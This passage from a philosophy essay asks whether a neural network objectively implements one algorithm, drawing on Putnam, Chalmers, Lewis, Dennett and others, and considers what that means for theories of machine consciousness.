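Putnam's argument uses only the states that a system passed through on one occasion. Chalmers (1996) replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that a system runs a program only if it would follow all the program's rules, including those that a particular run doesn't use. A rock fails this requirement because slightly different conditions could have sent it into quite different states.

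The requirement is fairly easy to meet if the program takes no input. Chalmers showed that a system needs only a reliable clock and a *dial*, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock goes through a dependable sequence of states. Each new dial setting produces another sequence, which we can match to parts of the program that the first run didn't use.

It is harder to wrongly describe a machine as running a program when the program takes inputs, but it is still possible. Chalmers compares two machines that output 0 whatever number they receive. One outputs 0 immediately, while the other first tests whether the number is prime. If we add a dial and a complete record of past inputs to the first machine, we can group its states so that it counts as running the second machine's program. This seems plainly wrong, since the first machine never tests whether a number is prime.

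His solution was to consider programs whose states have several parts, each with its own rule for changing. To run such a program, a physical system needs a separate region for each part, and every combination of the regions' states has to lead to the combination that the rules specify. Regrouping states is no longer enough to make a system count as running the program, because each region would have to store the previous states of all the regions. With three regions, the records would triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10^47 times as long.

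Sutter and colleagues' theorem about unlimited alignment maps uses a similar trick, re-expressing a layer so that each new number identifies the whole input. The numbers don't need to grow, because the theorem treats activations as real numbers, which can hold unlimited information. But the construction breaks the rule about separate regions, because each new number generally depends on many units.

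If we treat groups of units as regions, this rule also favours M over the rotated version of M*. In N, M's two inner variables have two units each, while the rotated D1 and D2 both depend on the first two units. But the rule is too strict for trained networks. In the network that Geiger and colleagues trained on the two-pairs task, M appeared only after they rotated the axes of a hidden layer, so M's variables shared units there. Chalmers noticed a related problem with computers that move a variable's value from one part of memory to another. He suspected that a looser rule might work, but left it for others to find.

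He held that a system runs many programs at once. Which one we mention may depend on our purposes, but each is objectively there. His reply to Putnam therefore supports the claim that M is true of N, but it gives no reason to privilege M.

### What could physics single out?

Hemmo and Shenker ask whether physics could single out one of the remaining computations. They start with an idea from statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of large systems by the behaviour of their particles. A *microstate* is the exact state of a system, and a *macrostate* is a group of microstates that share some feature, such as how energy is distributed. We can group microstates in infinitely many ways. A computation requires a physical process and a particular grouping of its states, but the laws of physics govern only the process and do not make one grouping more real than another.

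A system's surroundings don't determine which description of it is privileged. A screen responds to certain voltages in a computer chip, which seems to make those voltages the relevant ones, but a thermometer next to the chip responds to its heat. We could say the screen's response counts because a person reads the screen, but a person's brain also has many features that respond to the surroundings in different ways, and we would have to explain which of those count. The same problem arises for anything else we add to the explanation.

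Hemmo and Shenker think we can stop this regress only by assuming that certain macrostates of an observer's brain are identical with the observer's experiences. A laptop appears to us to run a word processor because our experiences are brain states that respond to the relevant features of the laptop. This gives the favoured computation a physical basis, but only relative to observers like us. It also means computation no longer explains why the observers have minds.

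Their argument applies only partly to N. The second hidden layer acts as the surroundings of the first, and all it receives from the first two units is their sum. No regrouping of the second layer's states can therefore recover which of the two shapes was larger. N's structure rules out "the first shape is larger" as something later layers could use, but it leaves more than one candidate description. When the objects are numbers, we can describe what the second layer receives as the size of the difference between the shapes, or only as whether they differ.

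### Stricter mappings

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computation in Physical Systems* describes many other attempts to limit how we match physical states to computational ones. One of the most recent is Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's robust mapping account, published in 2024.

Suppose a rock warming in the morning sun passes through four temperatures. If we label them 0, 1, 0 and 1, the rock seems to run a NOT gate that receives its own output as its next input. Anderson and Piccinini object that the temperature carries too much information. The label 0 indicates only that a 1 comes next, but the temperature also indicates whether this is the first 0 or the second. They require each physical state to carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state we match it to. They also require the physical transitions to match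 the computational ones, and each value of each variable to correspond to a state of some part of the system.

We can try this on N with 0s and 1s as the objects. When the shapes differ, M's variable B1 is 0, and the first two hidden units are either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. M passes if we consider only effects on later layers, because both possibilities have the same effect there. If we also consider earlier steps, M fails, because the units' values depend on which shape was the 1, while B1's value doesn't.

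With larger numbers, M fails even if we test only its forward predictions. Suppose both pairs differ, so M predicts a yes. Learning that the shapes differ by exactly 200 should make us slightly less confident in that answer, because N then outputs no if the faces differ by 1. On a strict version of the account, N therefore does not run M on these inputs, although M is wrong only about once in a million.

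The account excludes the rock but may not exclude the rotated M*. With 0s and 1s, every physical state we match to a given value of D2 leads to the same answer, just as M* requires. To exclude M*, we would have to deny that a direction across several units counts as a part of the network. We would then also have to reject M in the trained network, where it appears only after a rotation.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who think that every system computes something can either accept all of the many computations that remain or look for one with a special status, perhaps the most accurate description at the lowest physical level. For a neural network, that would be a description of the chip's physics, which is even more detailed than the list of weights. It would be privileged, but it would not help us choose between M and M*.

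### If implementation is cheap

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept all the computations because even a contrived alignment map gives us control over the network, at least in principle. If we carry out the interventions that the map specifies, the network does what the algorithm predicts. Anyone who wants to rule out some maps as unnatural therefore needs a reason other than control.

They suggest reading Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a recipe for gaining control, and compare it with an older family of results that most people find reassuring. Those results show that an agent that behaves successfully in certain ways must contain corresponding internal structure. Like the theorem, the older results don't restrict how we translate between the agent's states and that structure.

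On the permissive view, a network runs a great many algorithms, which differ only in how much they explain. Geiger and colleagues hold that how much an algorithm explains depends partly on the goals, limitations and background knowledge of the people who want the explanation. But once we say what we want from a description, the network determines which descriptions provide it. If someone wants the shortest route home, the roads determine which route that is. Similarly, if we want a description that still works on new inputs, the network determines which descriptions do. So the permissive view allows an objective ranking once we say what we want, and denies only that there is a ranking before that.

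Their definition of implementation also relates two causal models, so we have to describe a physical object mathematically before we can apply the definition to it. That is hard for a brain, but a neural network's weights already provide a description, so we don't have to decide how to divide the network into parts, as we would with a rock.

However, the network is itself a computational description of a physical system, such as a chip that stores N's activations as patterns of charge in whatever memory is free. If every computational description is only an interpretation, then so is the claim that the chip runs N. Someone who denies for this reason that N really runs M should also deny that the chip really runs N. Few interpretability researchers would accept that conclusion, so they have a reason to think that computational descriptions can be objectively true, but not that only one is.

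### Natural properties

People who believe that one description is privileged need something in the world that makes it so. One candidate is David Lewis's idea of *natural* properties, which he developed in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983).

Lewis's idea helps with a puzzle that Nelson Goodman published in the 1950s. Something is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. It is *bleen* if the colours are swapped. "Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a date, but if we had grown up with "grue" and "bleen", we would need to mention the date to define "green".

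M and M* are related in a similar way. D2 is 1 when B1 and B2 are equal, and B2 is 1 when D1 and D2 are equal. Whichever pair of variables we start from, the other pair looks contrived.

Lewis would say that the symmetry is only verbal. In his view, a few perfectly natural properties make things genuinely similar and give them their causal powers, and other properties are natural to the extent that we can define them simply in terms of these. If the activations of N's units are fairly natural, then B2 is more natural than D2, because we can define B2 by saying that the third and fourth units are equal, while a definition of D2 has to mention all four. We could then also apply the criterion of shortness in a language fixed by natural properties rather than by our choice.

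The main difficulty is finding out which properties are natural. Lewis looked to physics for natural properties, such as mass and charge. But defining one unit's activation in terms of charge would take an extremely long definition, which would change if the network moved to a chip that stored numbers differently. How natural a variable was could then depend on the hardware instead of the network. Chalmers also doubted that there was an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could serve this purpose. He added that the distinction would have to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter.

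### Similar states

In *Triviality arguments against functionalism*, Godfrey-Smith takes a more modest approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he requires that the physical states we group together be physically similar. This excludes Putnam's groups, which can contain any states at all. He also suggests combining this requirement with rules about causes and physical location like those Chalmers proposed.

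The problem is deciding what counts as similar. Suppose the shapes are numbers from 0 to 9. In N, the first two hidden units are (0, 0) when the shapes match, but they may be (1, 0) when the shapes differ by 1 and (9, 0) when they differ by 9. The state (1, 0) is much closer to (0, 0) than to (9, 0), but M groups it with (9, 0) because the shapes differ in both states.

We could reasonably reply that these two states are similar in the way that matters because they have the same effect on the answer. Similarity would then depend on causal effects, so the restriction would no longer add much to the intervention tests we already had.

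### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett offered another form of realism in *Real Patterns* (1991). He held that data contain a pattern if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit listing. The pattern is there whether or not anyone has noticed it. When the objects in the two-pairs task come in ten kinds, a table of answers takes 10,000 bits and M takes about 214, so M describes a real pattern by this standard.

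James Ladyman and Don Ross extended this idea in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), arguing that to exist is to be a real pattern. Roughly, a real pattern must support predictions about new cases and carry information that no more economical description captures. This would explain how a variable such as B1 can be as real as the units that carry it.

The main objection, which Dennett accepted, is that the same data can contain more than one real pattern. He imagined two observers who find different patterns in a noisy series, one simple with many errors and the other more complicated with fewer, and he denied that any deeper fact would settle which was right. When the objects are numbers from 0 to 200, M is likewise simpler but less accurate than the ratio description of N. Both describe real patterns, so this kind of realism doesn't give a single privileged description.

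It also has the problem that a description's length depends on the language it is written in. No sensible language would make M longer than the table for ten kinds of object, but the choice of language could reverse a gap of one bit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related proposal by Tyler Millhouse, which is to prefer the mapping that needs the shortest program to get from the physical description to the computational one. This also requires choosing a programming language.

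### Four tests for the criteria

We can now ask how far each criterion's choice depends on the network instead of on us. Four tests seem useful:

- *Language*: would the criterion make the same choice if we changed our notation or our way of measuring length?
- *Intrinsic*: would it make the same choice for an exact duplicate of the network with different surroundings or a different past?
- *Definite*: does it select a description outright, or only to some degree?
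- *Causal*: does the thing it measures affect what happens in the network?

The language test needs care because some apparent facts about a network are only notation. Suppose we double the weights into one of N's hidden units and halve the weights out of it. The unit's activation doubles, but the output stays the same on every input, so it is a matter of convention that the unit has the value 1 rather than 2. Whether the unit is zero is not a matter of convention, and B1 depends only on this, because on real inputs N's first two units are equal only when both are zero.

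By contrast, rotating the axes before applying ReLU generally changes what the network computes, even if we reverse the rotation afterwards, because ReLU acts on each unit separately. N's units are therefore more than a convenient set of axes. In parts of a network that only add and multiply by fixed weights, the axes can be purely conventional.

The table gives one way to judge the criteria.

| Criterion | Language | Intrinsic | Definite | Causal |
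|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortness | fails unless the gap is large | passes once we fix a language | passes, apart from ties | fails |
| Causal match | passes once we fix the parts | passes | passes only for exact fits | passes |
| Using every variable | passes once we fix the parts | passes if we allow all possible inputs | usually a matter of degree | passes |
| Stability across inputs | mostly passes | fails | a matter of degree | passes in part |
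| Training history | mostly passes | fails | often fails | affects only how the weights arose |
| Convergence | fails | fails | a matter of degree | fails |
| Purpose | fails | fails | passes if the purpose is precise | only through what people do |

*Shortness* has trouble with the causal test because a description's length has no effect on the network. A defender can reply that a short description often captures a structure that does have effects. For example, N compares the shapes only once, so a single change to that comparison affects every answer that depends on it. But the structure has those effects however long its description is. When two descriptions differ in length by less than a bit, as M and M* do in the three-gate language, it is hard to believe that the shorter one has a special status in the network.

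*Causal match* struggles mainly with definiteness, since few trained networks fit a simple algorithm exactly. But something can be real and still come in degrees. If one network follows M in 99% of interventions and another in 50%, the difference between them is real, even if we have to choose what percentage counts as a match. A harder problem is that causal match doesn't select a level of detail. Its defender can reply that true descriptions at different levels don't compete, but this gives up the idea that exactly one of them is privileged.

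The requirement that a network *use every variable* in its description does well on the causal test. It excludes the rotated D1, and in N this needs no threshold, because D1 has no effect at all on the later layers. In a large network, nearly everything may have some small effect, so use would be a matter of degree and the criterion would need a threshold. Of all the criteria, this one gives the best reason to think that M's advantage over the rotated M* is a fact about N.

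*Stability* depends on a range of inputs, which usually comes from outside the network. A relation to something outside can still be real, just as whether a key fits a lock depends on both objects and not on anyone's opinion. The inputs that a network receives in use could supply a range that no researcher chose. The drawback is that if we gave the network a new job, its privileged description might change while every weight stayed the same.

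Training history may be a fact that privileges one description of a network, but it isn't a fact about how the network now works. Similarly, a genuine banknote differs from a perfect forgery in its history, although no machine that examines only the notes can tell them apart. Using history to choose a description also conflicts with a principle that Maudlin relies on in *Computation and Consciousness*. He argues that computational structure depends on physical structure, so two physically identical brains must perform the same computations.

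*Convergence* is harder to defend as a source of privilege, because deleting every other network would not change how N works. Agreement among learners may still be evidence of a deeper fact, such as a regularity in the data, but then that fact is what privileges the description, and we would have to show that N uses it.

If the criterion is purpose, no description is privileged until someone has a goal for it to serve. The best reply to this objection is that once the goal is set, which description serves it best can be as objective as which route home is shortest.

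### If experience depends on the algorithm

On some theories of mind, whether a system has experiences depends on which algorithm it runs. If one of these theories is true, how we choose between descriptions of a network affects whether we conclude that it has experiences, so it matters what kind of fact the choice reflects.

Suppose a theory held that systems running M have a certain feeling and systems running M* don't. Both algorithms fit N under suitable matchings. A researcher might prefer M because it is shorter or makes N easier to repair, and this preference might lead to good experiments. But convenience can't determine whether N has the feeling, and another researcher might have good reasons to prefer M*. Hemmo and Shenker raise a similar worry that if an outside observer determined what a brain computes, your experience might change or vanish when the observer left.

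We could avoid choosing one description by saying that every algorithm a system runs gives rise to its own experiences. Chalmers suggests assigning minds to pairs of a system and a program it runs, so a future computer running two sophisticated AI programs at once might have two minds. Hemmo and Shenker point out that a single brain might also have two minds. This may be tolerable if few systems meet the conditions for running a complicated program.

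The view that a system's experiences depend on the algorithms it runs is much harder to accept if implementation is as easy as Geiger and colleagues allow. Sutter and colleagues' theorem would then imply that two networks with the same behaviour generally run the same algorithms, and so have the same experiences, whatever happens inside them. Putnam similarly thought his own argument showed that *functionalism*, the theory that mental states are defined by how a system is organised, implies behaviourism, on which only behaviour matters. Geiger and colleagues offer their account as part of a theory of explanation, and it works better for that purpose than it would as a theory of experience.

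A supporter of the algorithmic theory could instead insist on the strictest causal criteria, such as requiring separate parts that the network uses. Even these criteria face a difficulty, because they depend on what would happen in situations that never arise.

Suppose N receives four 0s, so every hidden unit is zero. Before the run, someone cuts the connections leaving the first two hidden units. Those connections would have carried only zeros on this input, so the cut changes no activation. But M no longer fits the network, because a difference between the shapes would no longer affect the answer. If N has an experience on this run because it runs M, then the cut must remove the experience without changing anything that happens during the run.

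Chalmers reports that Maudlin used a more elaborate case of this kind to argue that cognition does not rest on computation. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues against Chalmers that over a limited period, every open physical system passes through the same sequence of states as a given program does on a particular run. If only what actually happens can matter to experience, the requirement that excluded Putnam's rock cannot be used to rule out these systems. Chalmers thinks that what would have happened also matters. He denies that a wind-up toy that went through the same sequence of states as a person would have a mind, because it could work in only one way. This seems right about intelligence, which involves coping with changed circumstances, but it is less obvious for an experience that lasts a second.

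We would also need to know whether a network that follows the relevant algorithm in 97% of interventions has the experience, lacks it, or has it to some extent. A supporter can say that experience comes in degrees or has vague boundaries. That may be true, but experience would then have to be vague in the same way as the criterion, and a threshold that researchers chose for convenience gives no reason to expect that.

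Much of the recent debate concerns whether the inner algorithm matters to experience at all. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar argues that it doesn't. He discusses a case named after the philosopher Ned Block, in which a computer full of spreadsheets replaces someone's brain. Each row lists a possible signal from the senses, the signal to send to the muscles, and the sheet to open next. The entries are chosen so that the body behaves exactly as before. The spreadsheets are a vast version of our table of answers, with no inner steps like B1 and B2.

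On the view that Pelczar calls mainstream functionalism and describes as currently dominant, this system could lack a mind because its internal processing is wrong. He defends the rival view that only the relation between a brain's inputs and outputs matters. He claims that, as a law of nature, systems with the same input–output properties have the same conscious experiences. If he is right, the choice between M, M* and the table makes no difference to what a system feels.

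To support this, he adapts Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument. In the original, someone switches part of a person's brain back and forth between two circuits that do the same job. If the person's experience changed with each switch, they could not notice, because everything they thought and said would stay the same. The argument is much weaker when the two circuits share only their inputs and outputs, because a mainstream functionalist can reply that the circuits differ in exactly the processing that noticing depends on.

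Block defends nearly the opposite view in work from 2025 that Pelczar cites. He thinks the biology of brains contributes something no algorithm could, so a machine could run all the algorithms of a human brain and still have no experiences. In Hemmo and Shenker's identity theory, experience also depends on physical states rather than computations. For these philosophers, as for Pelczar, the choice between M and M* can't determine whether N feels anything.

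The choice of description matters only on the view between these extremes. Pelczar lists Eric Schwitzgebel's 2025 work as a recent defence of that view for consciousness. Interpretability could give the view's supporters evidence about which variables a network really uses. But they could not tell whether the network has experiences just from finding that one description is the shortest, or that most networks share it.
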